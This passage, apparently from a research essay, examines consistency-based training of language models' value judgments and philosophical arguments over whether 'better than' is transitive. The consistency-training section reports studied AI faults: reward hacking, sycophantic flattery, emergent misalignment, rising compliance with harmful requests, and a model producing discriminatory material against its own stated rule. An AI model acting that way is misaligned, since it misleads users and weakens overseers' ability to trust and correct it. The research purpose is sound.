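The test labels also limit what the other results can show. Norm Bank presents itself as a record of what its contributors thought, not as a standard of what is right. It also includes the commonsense part of ETHICS, so results on the two are not fully independent. ETHICS used English-speaking raters in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, required strong agreement among them (four out of five, for example) and discarded ambiguous items. High accuracy therefore means agreement with a majority on cases where the majority was clear. Considered exceptions are more likely to be among the discarded cases.

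### How much of the gain comes from the axiom

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The rule was crucial on Alpaca, where the search almost always gave every claim the same label without it. They still attribute most of ICM's success to predictability.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods built from ICM's ingredients and came to a different view. One method uses no search and does not optimize mutual predictability. For each pair of responses, it takes the untrained model's probabilities that "A is better" and "B is better" are true, labels the likelier claim True and the other False, and fine-tunes the model on these labels. On Alpaca, this almost matched fine-tuning on the correct labels. When they also used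 the model's earlier answers as examples for its later ones, the method closed 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels, across the datasets they tested.

The axiom may help so much with pairs because it cancels the model's general tendency to call claims true. Suppose the model's score for "A is better" is b + q and its score for "B is better" is b − q, where b is that tendency and q is the difference in quality as the model sees it. If b is large, the model will accept both claims. Subtracting the second score from the first removes b and leaves 2q, so the axiom can reveal a preference that b obscured. But q comes from the pretrained model, and if it has the wrong sign, the axiom will reveal the wrong preference just as clearly.

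Much of ICM's gain may not depend on coherence. On Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues found that putting one example with a random label in the prompt brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The model seems to have learned from the example what the task was. They also report that a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts may have lowered the untrained model's scores, which would make any method look more effective. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so that result wasn't fully label-free.

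They also could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca with the published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right. Label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer without correct labels could not have known when to stop the search.

When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, but the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches a model something new, whereas the label-free methods only draw out what it has already learned.

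These experiments covered helpfulness, truthfulness, arithmetic and guessing an author's gender. We don't yet know how the credit divides on moral questions, especially for claims with no natural opposite to pair them with.

### Why coherence leaves content open

The four classical axioms do not distinguish an agent's values from their opposite. If a utility function u represents one agent's preferences, then −u represents the preferences of an agent that ranks every pair of gambles in reverse, and both agents satisfy the axioms. A penalty computed from those axioms alone must therefore give both agents the same score.

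An earlier method ran into a version of this problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activations instead of its answers. The method takes each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. It then trains a simple probe to turn them into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimize

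(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Neither term changes if a consistent probe swaps true and false throughout, so the search finds a line without determining which end of it is true. When Wen and colleagues compared this method with ICM, they used the correct answers to pick the better direction for each dataset. Even with that help, the first method reached only 53 per cent on Alpaca.

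In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that contrast-consistent search may sort claims by a prominent feature other than truth, such as whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with them. A character's opinions can be perfectly consistent, so they satisfy the formula as well as the truth does. Wen and colleagues agree that consistency alone has this problem and present mutual predictability as the answer.

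Predictability doesn't seem to be enough. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on harder data. They left out ICM because of the compute it requires, but included a method that needs less compute, reuses the model's own answers as examples, and had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

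Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with liberal and conservative statements about what ought to be done. They thought a good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political statements. All the label-free methods gave about equally confident scores to both. The researchers concede that this mixture is unrealistic, but the result suggests that a method can produce firm labels for contested value judgments without any sign that they are contested.

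Something similar may have happened with moral dilemmas. A commenter on a forum post announcing ICM, also titled *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, described running the method on everyday dilemmas and periodically asking the model to explain its labels. The model came to describe one group as restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This is only an anecdote, and a model's explanation of its labels may be inaccurate. But a thoughtful person would sometimes choose restraint and sometimes risk, so dividing acts into these two groups doesn't show which act is better.

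Training for mutual predictability, like training for transitivity, can also preserve a prejudice. If a model always treats harm to poor people as less serious, its judgments don't conflict. If it does so in nine comparisons out of ten, the other judgments don't predict the fair one, so raising mutual predictability would tend to reverse it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical case for trusting the pretrained model. It proves that, among a broad class of methods that favour simple sets of answers, using the best available approximation to the process that generated the data gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. In practice, that approximation is a pretrained model. However, the theorem defines accuracy as the chance of matching an answer drawn from the process that generated the data. That process can be one that gives correct answers in arithmetic,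 but for moral questions it is more likely to be what people write, in which case the theorem guarantees conformity to human opinion, including its errors.

The paper also compares coherence optimization to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by revising principles and particular judgments until they agree. In Rawls's account, a person may revise either one when they conflict. A training program needs some rule for deciding which to revise.

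*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. The researchers asked a model to state its rule for handling certain requests, then checked whether it followed the rule. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it would refuse to produce discriminatory material, then wrote some when asked. Training can remove this kind of mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the stated rule. Training the behaviour cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Training the rule left the behaviour alone but made the model's description of it more accurate, so that another model could predict refusals 92 per cent of the time instead of 36. The consistency score rewards both changes, so someone who cares about harm has to decide that the behaviour should change and check that the rule is worth following.

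### When consistency entrenches a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. None of the seven uses the axioms of choice, but all, like ICM, build their training signal from the model's own output.

The faults were reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded; emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice leads to harmful behaviour in other areas; sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem; and reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews.

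Two of the methods, activation consistency training and bias-augmented consistency training, resemble training for symmetry. Both use pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue that tends to bring out the fault, such as the user's own mistaken answer. Bias-augmented training teaches the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answered the one without it. Activation training instead makes the model's internal activations match across the two prompts. The last two columns show how these methods changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

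| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading clues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a coherent strategy. Their sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise every time, while reward hacking took many forms. The sycophantic models also flattered users in response to clean prompts, so training them to repeat their clean answers spread the flattery. Earlier researchers found that the same two methods reduce sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly sound.

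Africa and Mani also prove a result about when choosing among a model's answers makes a fault more common. Suppose a method draws k answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score S, which might be the model's confidence. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, picking the top-scoring answer makes the fault at least as common as it was, and increasing k can only make it more common or leave it unchanged. If η never rises with s, the effect is reversed. For example, if half of a model's answers are flattering and every flattering answer scores higher than every frank one, the top-scoring answer will be flattering 75 per cent of the time when k is two, and about 94 per cent when k is four.

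A developer with some way to recognize the fault can estimate η before training. In these experiments, η was nearly flat in most cases, so selection should have had little effect. Yet some changes were large, even when k was 1 and there was nothing to select from. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the style and content of the answers on which the model trains, though they leave the full causal explanation open. Training a model on its own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and hardly affected sycophancy. Methods that added scoring or revision did increase sycophancy, by 4.2 points in one case and 7.8 in another, so selection may still matter for that fault.

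On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama 3.1 models and left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained with human feedback. But on a separate test of harmful requests, where higher scores mean more compliance, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training.

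Later work on reasoning has found similar problems with majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that accuracy can rise at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

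Value comparisons may be harder for this kind of training than mathematics. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which training on a wrong majority answer still does some good. If the right answer is 12 and most samples say 15, training wrongly rewards 15 but rightly gives no reward to 9, 20 and every other wrong answer. A choice between A and B has only one wrong answer, so if the majority wrongly prefers A, training withholds reward only from B, the right answer.

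*TRUER* trains a separate model to correct the votes, using other problems with known answers. To use this method for value judgments, someone would first have to supply the known answers.

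## Transitivity and the case for cycles in what is better

A method that trains a model to avoid cycles, such as REPAIR, treats every cycle as an error. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent with cyclic preferences but together are certain to leave it worse off. Some philosophers reply that a few cycles are correct, because A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

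### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who could have any of three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the grander title makes up for slightly lower pay. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. A corrupt dean knows this and makes three offers:

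1. The candidate holds A and pays $20 to swap it for C.
2. The candidate pays another $20 to swap C for B.
3. The candidate pays another $20 to swap B for A.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

The pump works only if the candidate will pay for a preferred contract. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y, and so would pay something to trade Y for X. The candidate must also treat each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the candidate knows the dean's whole plan, and that only the third trade costs money. At the third offer the candidate would swap B for A⁻, which is contract A with less money, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A⁻. The candidate would rather have C, and so accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

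In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a persistent exploiter can catch even an agent who looks ahead. But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) points out a weakness in that result. It assumes that the agent would stay rational, and trust their own later choices, even after making an irrational one. Gustafsson's repaired version avoids this assumption, because trading stops as soon as the candidate accepts an offer:

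1. The dean offers A⁻ in exchange for A, which amounts to charging the candidate for keeping the same contract.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B. They prefer A⁻ to B, so they accept the first offer and pay for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer version that can cost such an agent more than $1,000,000.

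The candidate could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson considers six accounts of it and rejects them all. If the candidate still prefers C at the third offer, refusing it means acting against their own preference. If adopting the plan changes that preference, the candidate escapes only by giving up their cyclic preferences. Gustafsson also sees no reason to care about sticking to a past decision for its own sake once the reasons for it have gone.

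Defenders of resolute choice can answer that people should judge a policy as a whole, and that this candidate loses nothing by refusing every offer. That answer may satisfy a developer who cares only about behaviour, because the dean cannot exploit a model that never pays for what it could keep for free, whatever its preferences are.

The argument also concerns preferences that guide choices, so it doesn't rule out a circle of three outcomes, each better than the next. Ruling that out requires the further premise that a rational person can always prefer the better of two outcomes, and a defender of cycles may deny that premise.

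### Pains that grow milder and longer

The best-known cases for cycles in betterness come from Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a typical one by Rachels. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on, because a little relief isn't worth a hundredfold increase in duration. Yet Z seems better than A to many people. Rachels (1998) explains this by arguing that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

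In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking audiences around the world two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether it would be better to live a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, or one with 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter pain in the first case, and over 95 per cent choose the extra bite in the second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 90 per cent gave both answers. Yet a long enough series of steps, each to a slightly milder but longer pain, leads from the torture to the extra bite.

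These informal polls show that both judgments are common. But the first question doesn't specify the intensity or duration, so nobody in the audience judged every step of a particular series. People who agreed with the general claim might still reject one of its instances.

Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now argues only that three attractive claims can't all be true:

- "Better than" is transitive.
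- A slight reduction in pain does not make up for a much longer duration.
- Mild pain, however long it lasts, is not as bad as a long period of agony.

He compares himself to a juggler who has to let one ball drop and can't bear to lose any of them.

Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being, drop the third claim and accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin replies that their view also commits them to a conclusion few people will accept, that giving enough people one lick of a lollipop each could justify an innocent person's years of agony and lonely death.

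We give up less than it may seem by dropping the second claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of t years of pain at intensity i is i × t/(t + 10), so each extra year adds less badness than the one before. The intensity starts at 100, and at each step it falls by 3.8 while the duration doubles.

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 9.1 |
| D | 88.6 | 8 | 39.4 |
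| G | 77.2 | 64 | 66.8 |
| H | 73.4 | 128 | 68.1 |
| I | 69.6 | 256 | 67.0 |
| Z | 5 | about 34 million | 5.0 |

The outcomes get worse from A to H, then improve, and Z is better than A. The formula gives each outcome one number, so there is no cycle. But it implies that 256 years of severe pain are slightly better than 128 years of slightly more severe pain. Most of Temkin's audiences would probably disagree, but people have no experience of pain that lasts that long, and their judgment here seems easier to give up than the one about torture.

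The equal steps in this example also avoid an earlier objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve. They pointed out that if the pain falls by ever smaller amounts, it may never become mild, just as the runner in Zeno's paradox never arrives if he keeps covering half the remaining distance. Carlson regards this as a technical flaw that a more careful description of the series can fix.

### The self-torturer

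Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone attached to a device that delivers a constant electric current. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the person may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but can never turn it back down. Adjacent settings feel the same, so each turn seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 the person would have $10 million and would gladly return it all to escape the pain. The person therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought these preferences natural. His solution was a form of resolute choice, in which the person picks a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeps to it.

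At least one of these preferences seems to be mistaken. If the harms of the steps add up, and 1,000 steps together harm the person more than $10 million benefits them, then at least one step must harm them more than its $10,000 benefits them. The early steps may still be worth taking, especially if the first $10,000 is worth more to the person than the last.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) reject the assumption that no single step makes a difference to how the person feels. Suppose the person visits each setting many times and records the level of discomfort. Two settings feel the same if they produce the same distribution of reports. If every setting felt the same as the next in this sense, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, which it doesn't. So some steps must change the distribution, even if the person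 can't notice the change by comparing two settings directly. For example, the chance of slight discomfort might be 18 per cent at setting 10 and 19 per cent at setting 11. The person has to decide whether it is worth accepting that extra percentage point for $10,000.

Someone could grant that the steps make a difference and still say that each is too slight to outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this reasoning to a rule of thumb that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the first respect and decide on the second. If the options differ clearly in both, people need another rule, such as going by the more important respect.

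In an example they adapt from Tversky, an employer compares three applicants and treats scores that differ by one point or less as similar.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers x to y and y to z because the candidates in each pair have similar intelligence and the first has more experience. Between x and z, both differences are large, so the employer goes by intelligence and prefers z. The self-torturer similarly ignores each small increase in pain, but cannot ignore the total increase when comparing setting 0 with setting 1,000.

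Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend comparing each setting with a distant one instead. The person might judge that setting 11, with its money, is worth $60,000 more than setting 0, and that setting 749 is worth $50,000 less. These prices can't form a cycle, because each setting gets a single number, so they can't show that the person's considered preferences were transitive all along. Voorhoeve and Binmore also suggest repeating the exercise from setting 1,000 and comparing some distant settings directly. Agreement among these methods would be evidence of transitivity, since the methods could have disagreed.

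The self-torturer case is therefore good evidence that a person's preferences can cycle, but little evidence that betterness can. The same two things, pain and money, matter in every comparison, and the person overlooks the pain in most of them.

In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve extends this explanation to Rachels and Temkin's cases and adds psychologists' finding that people asked to rate a past episode of pain often give little weight to how long it lasted. The similarity rule may explain why A seems better than B, and neglect of duration may explain why Z seems better than A. This makes the cycle weaker evidence against transitivity, but it casts doubt on both kinds of judgment without showing which to revise.

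### Considerations that depend on the pair

Temkin explains the judgments differently, and on his account they could all be correct. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on features of that outcome. Each outcome could then have its own score, and transitivity would follow. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what the outcome is compared with. It may be right to multiply intensity by duration when comparing neighbouring pains, but to consider whether the pain ruins a life when comparing torture with mosquito bites.

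One of Temkin's main examples is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. In outcome A, a billion people have a welfare level of 100. A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus another billion at level 50, whose lives are well worth living. In B, all two billion are at level 80. A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because it only adds good lives. B seems better than A+, because total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off. Yet many people think A is better than B, partly because repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

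Temkin's explanation depends on the inequality in A+. This inequality counts against A+ when it is compared with B, because the worse-off people could have been as well off as everyone else, but not when it is compared with A, because those people would not have existed. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* (2005) criticizes the idea that equality can matter differently depending on which outcomes are being compared.

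These judgments break transitivity but need not form a cycle. A cycle would require A+ to be better than A, and many people would say only that it is not worse. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, notes that A and A+ might be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In that case, A is better than B and B is better than A+, but A is not better than A+. He cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura implying that such judgments are safe from money pumps.

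Temkin's 2014 article gives another example. Ten billion people at level 1,000 can settle a new planet in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Existing people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| IV | 1,100 | Group C at 800 |
| V | 800 | Group C at 1,100 |
| VI | 800 | Group D at 1,100 |

Temkin assesses these outcomes on the Narrow Person-Affecting View, on which the goal is to make particular people as well off as possible, and creating extra happy people does not count as an improvement. IV and V are equally good because the same people exist in both and their gains and losses balance. V and VI are equally good because one new group replaces another. But IV is better than VI. The existing people are better off in IV, and group C has no complaint, since the alternative is not to exist.

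One could read this as a fact about what we should choose instead of which outcome is better. The existing people may have a special duty not to sacrifice one another for people who would otherwise never exist, even if an outsider would rank IV and VI equally. Temkin resists such readings elsewhere by asking which of two outcomes we should hope for, not only which we should bring about. But his examples there involve infinite populations, which raise problems for most views about value.

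Even if value is comparative in Temkin's sense, cycles don't automatically follow. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield distinguishes a weaker and a stronger reading of the view and argues that it gives intransitivity very limited support. Muñoz argues that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, provided that they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. In the job applicant example, transitivity fails although the applicants' scores stay fixed. On this account, the threat to transitivity comes from how an agent combines several considerations.

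### Broome, Nebel and vagueness

John Broome claims that "better than" is transitive by its logic, based on an analogy with other comparatives. Being taller means having more height, and if A has more height than B and B has more than C, then A has more than C. If being better means having more goodness, then "better than" is transitive for the same reason.

Temkin grants that people may use the phrase this way. But he is asking whether, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to that comparison. In his view, the meaning of a word can't tell us whether such reasons form a cycle. This seems right. Even if Broome is correct about what "better" means, Temkin can restate his examples with another word, and a developer still has to decide whether to train a model not to make the cyclic judgments they describe.

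Nebel offers an argument that depends less on the word. He combines pleasures and pains in one series:

- A: about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony.
- B: half as many years of slightly stronger pleasure, and two years of slightly milder pain.
- The series continues in this way, halving the duration of the pleasure and doubling that of the pain.
- Z: three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of very mild pain.

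Anyone who accepts the earlier cases should find each outcome here worse than the one before. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly stronger but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. They should also think that A is bad overall, Z is good overall, and Z is better than A.

Nebel then adds a principle that if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad too. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad, and so on through to Z. But Z was supposed to be good. Someone who believes in the cycle must therefore reject the principle or deny that anything is good or bad.

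A critic could say that the principle already assumes transitivity. If "bad" means "worse than some neutral life", the principle implies that whatever is worse than something worse than neutral is itself worse than neutral, which an opponent of transitivity might deny. Nebel separately defends the matching principle about goodness by arguing that nobody could want x, prefer y to x, and yet not want y. That is hard to dispute, and it makes his argument stronger than an appeal to grammar, though he admits that it isn't decisive.

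Nebel tentatively suggests that the fault lies in vagueness. The sorites paradox is the argument that one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, so there can be no heaps. The reasoning fails somewhere, though nobody can say at which grain. Health has several dimensions, and a slight rise in blood sugar seems unable to make someone unhealthy if their blood pressure greatly improves at the same time, but enough such trades will make them ill. Similarly, a slight change in the intensity of pain may seem never to outweigh a doubling of its duration, although at some unclear point in the series it does.

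In the formula used earlier, the turning point was H only because the denominator contained the number 10. A slightly different number could move it, and nothing in our experience of pain determines which number is right. If the turning point is vague, each step can look like a change for the worse even though not all of them are. This seems the best reply to the pain series, but it is weaker against mere addition, which has only three outcomes, with large differences between them.

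### Cycles in human choices

Tversky's 1969 experiments are the classic evidence that people have cyclic preferences. In one, he used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The participants saw the chances of winning as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Several participants tended to choose the larger prize between neighbours but preferred e to a, where the difference in probability was obvious. Tversky had selected his eight participants from a larger group because they seemed prone to this pattern, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, not that they are common. According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, participants who learned of their cycles typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere, rather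 than found an exception to transitivity.

People also vary from one occasion to the next, which makes a cycle hard to establish. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed earlier data and ran a new experiment of the same kind. They supposed that a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but that the ranking can change between choices. If P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y, then for any three options this implies

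P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each two thirds of the time. The left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the choices satisfy the condition, and the person could be switching among three transitive rankings. If each rate were 80 per cent, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Regenwetter and his colleagues found few violations of this condition beyond what chance would produce.

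Passing the test doesn't prove that someone never has cyclic preferences. A person who held one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50 per cent of the time and pass easily. Michael Birnbaum objected to the 2011 analysis partly because average choice rates don't show which answers occur together. Still, a few circular answers are no longer good evidence of a cyclic preference.

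Regenwetter and other colleagues later studied moral judgments, where the same caution applies. But small gambles are a poor guide to Temkin's cases. People may hesitate between gambles b and c and choose differently next time, whereas most of Temkin's audiences seem sure about torture and mosquito bites. Random variation doesn't explain a cycle in which a person is confident of every answer and repeats it on reflection. The better explanations are that the person is following a misleading rule of thumb, that one of the comparisons is vague, or that the cycle is real.

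### Where to enforce transitivity

Suppose a developer is unsure which of these explanations is right but trains a model for transitivity anyway. The model starts with 95 per cent confidence in each judgment in a cycle, and the developer discards cyclic sets of answers, as described earlier. If the cycle has three comparisons, the probability that the model now prefers torture to the extra mosquito bites is about 35 per cent. If the tester divides the same series into 26 comparisons, that probability is about 7 per cent. Which judgment survives therefore depends largely on the number of steps, which has no moral significance.

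A safer policy is to enforce transitivity only where a single consideration is at stake. If options differ only in how long the same pain lasts, or in how many people suffer the same injury, they all fall on one scale, so a cycle must be a mistake or noise. Muñoz's diagnosis supports this limit, since the problem he describes comes from combining several dimensions. The policy still catches errors like those DeepSeek-R1 14B made about city populations.

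An ideal with one name can still matter differently depending on which options are compared. People ordinarily speak of equality as one consideration, but Temkin thinks the same inequality can matter in one comparison and not in another. The restriction must therefore require that the options differ along a scale that stays the same for every pair.

Where several considerations are at stake, developers can still use weaker checks. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are ways to pick the best option in a whole series whether or not "better than" is transitive. A developer could ask a model to pick the best option and check that its choice doesn't depend on the order in which the options are presented. Nebel's principles also suggest checking that a model doesn't prefer an outcome it calls bad to one it calls good, a test that few defenders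 of cycles would want to fail.

Someone still has to make a moral judgment about which considerations count. The cycle that gpt-oss-20b formed among the athlete, the executive and the old woman seems to involve several, such as age, sex, fitness and occupation. A developer who thinks they all matter might leave the cycle alone, but one who thinks only the number of lives matters should regard the three people as equal and would have to correct all three answers.

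## Cycles in models' judgments and in pooled human judgments

If models' value judgments rarely formed cycles, it would hardly matter which cycles a developer corrects. Researchers disagree about how common cycles are, partly because they ask different questions and combine the answers differently. They also disagree about the cause. One possibility is that a model's answers pool the views of many people, since a group can produce a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking.

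### How orderly models' judgments are

The best-known evidence of order comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B", which left no room for written reasoning. They asked about pairs in both orders, combined the counts and fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ²:

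P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each answer were decided by a coin flip.

The choice of outcomes probably helps explain the low rate of cycles. In most trios drawn from this list, the outcomes differ greatly in value, and a model needs only common sense to rank a kayak below a fall in poverty and above an asteroid strike. Cycles are more likely among options that are close in value or good in different ways, and an average over random trios is weak evidence about how often they occur there. Consistent preferences also didn't guarantee good values, since GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for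 one Japanese life.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models a harder test. They took statements from the same collection and varied one feature of each, such as the depth of a recession, to get seven versions from least to most desirable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, human reviewers checked them, and the researchers kept the 100 series that GPT-5.5 could reliably put in the intended order. They then had the models compare every version with 30 other statements, judging each pair 10 times in each order.

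A model that prefers a mild recession to a deep one should choose the mild one at least as often against any given rival. A series of versions, ordered from worst to best, passes against a rival if the model's rate of choosing the version over the rival never falls along the series. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of these tests passed. Yet the same models picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two directly. The table shows the pass rates, in per cent, for the models that took the test both with and without reasoning.

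| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions.

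A model can fail this test without its preferences forming a cycle. If it chooses the fourth version over a rival 95 per cent of the time and the fifth version 90 per cent of the time, the series fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the rival. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above 50 per cent to below it. A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between versions. If it always picks the rival, its rate stays at zero and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average rates were notably flat, so part of its score may reflect firm preferences for or against a whole series.

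Moral judgments seem less orderly. Wasson and colleagues used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wanted a full set of answers from each of five models at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, 60 sets in all. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. The researchers read off the probability each model gave to each answer instead of sampling answers.

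In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Random answers would do this only about once in 416 sets, so the judgments were far from random. But when the researchers required a probability of at least 90 per cent for every answer, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also depended on the order of the two situations. In eight of the 30 combinations of model and severity, a ranking fitted in one order but not the other. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least wrong in the other, and most of the other principles also changed rank.

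### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers before they look for structure. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities they had for each pair of principles, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. All four rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets of probabilities that went into it, so the apparent shared moral outlook may come partly from the averaging.

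For example, suppose a model compares three wrongs, A, B and C, in two presentation orders. The table gives the probability of each judgment.

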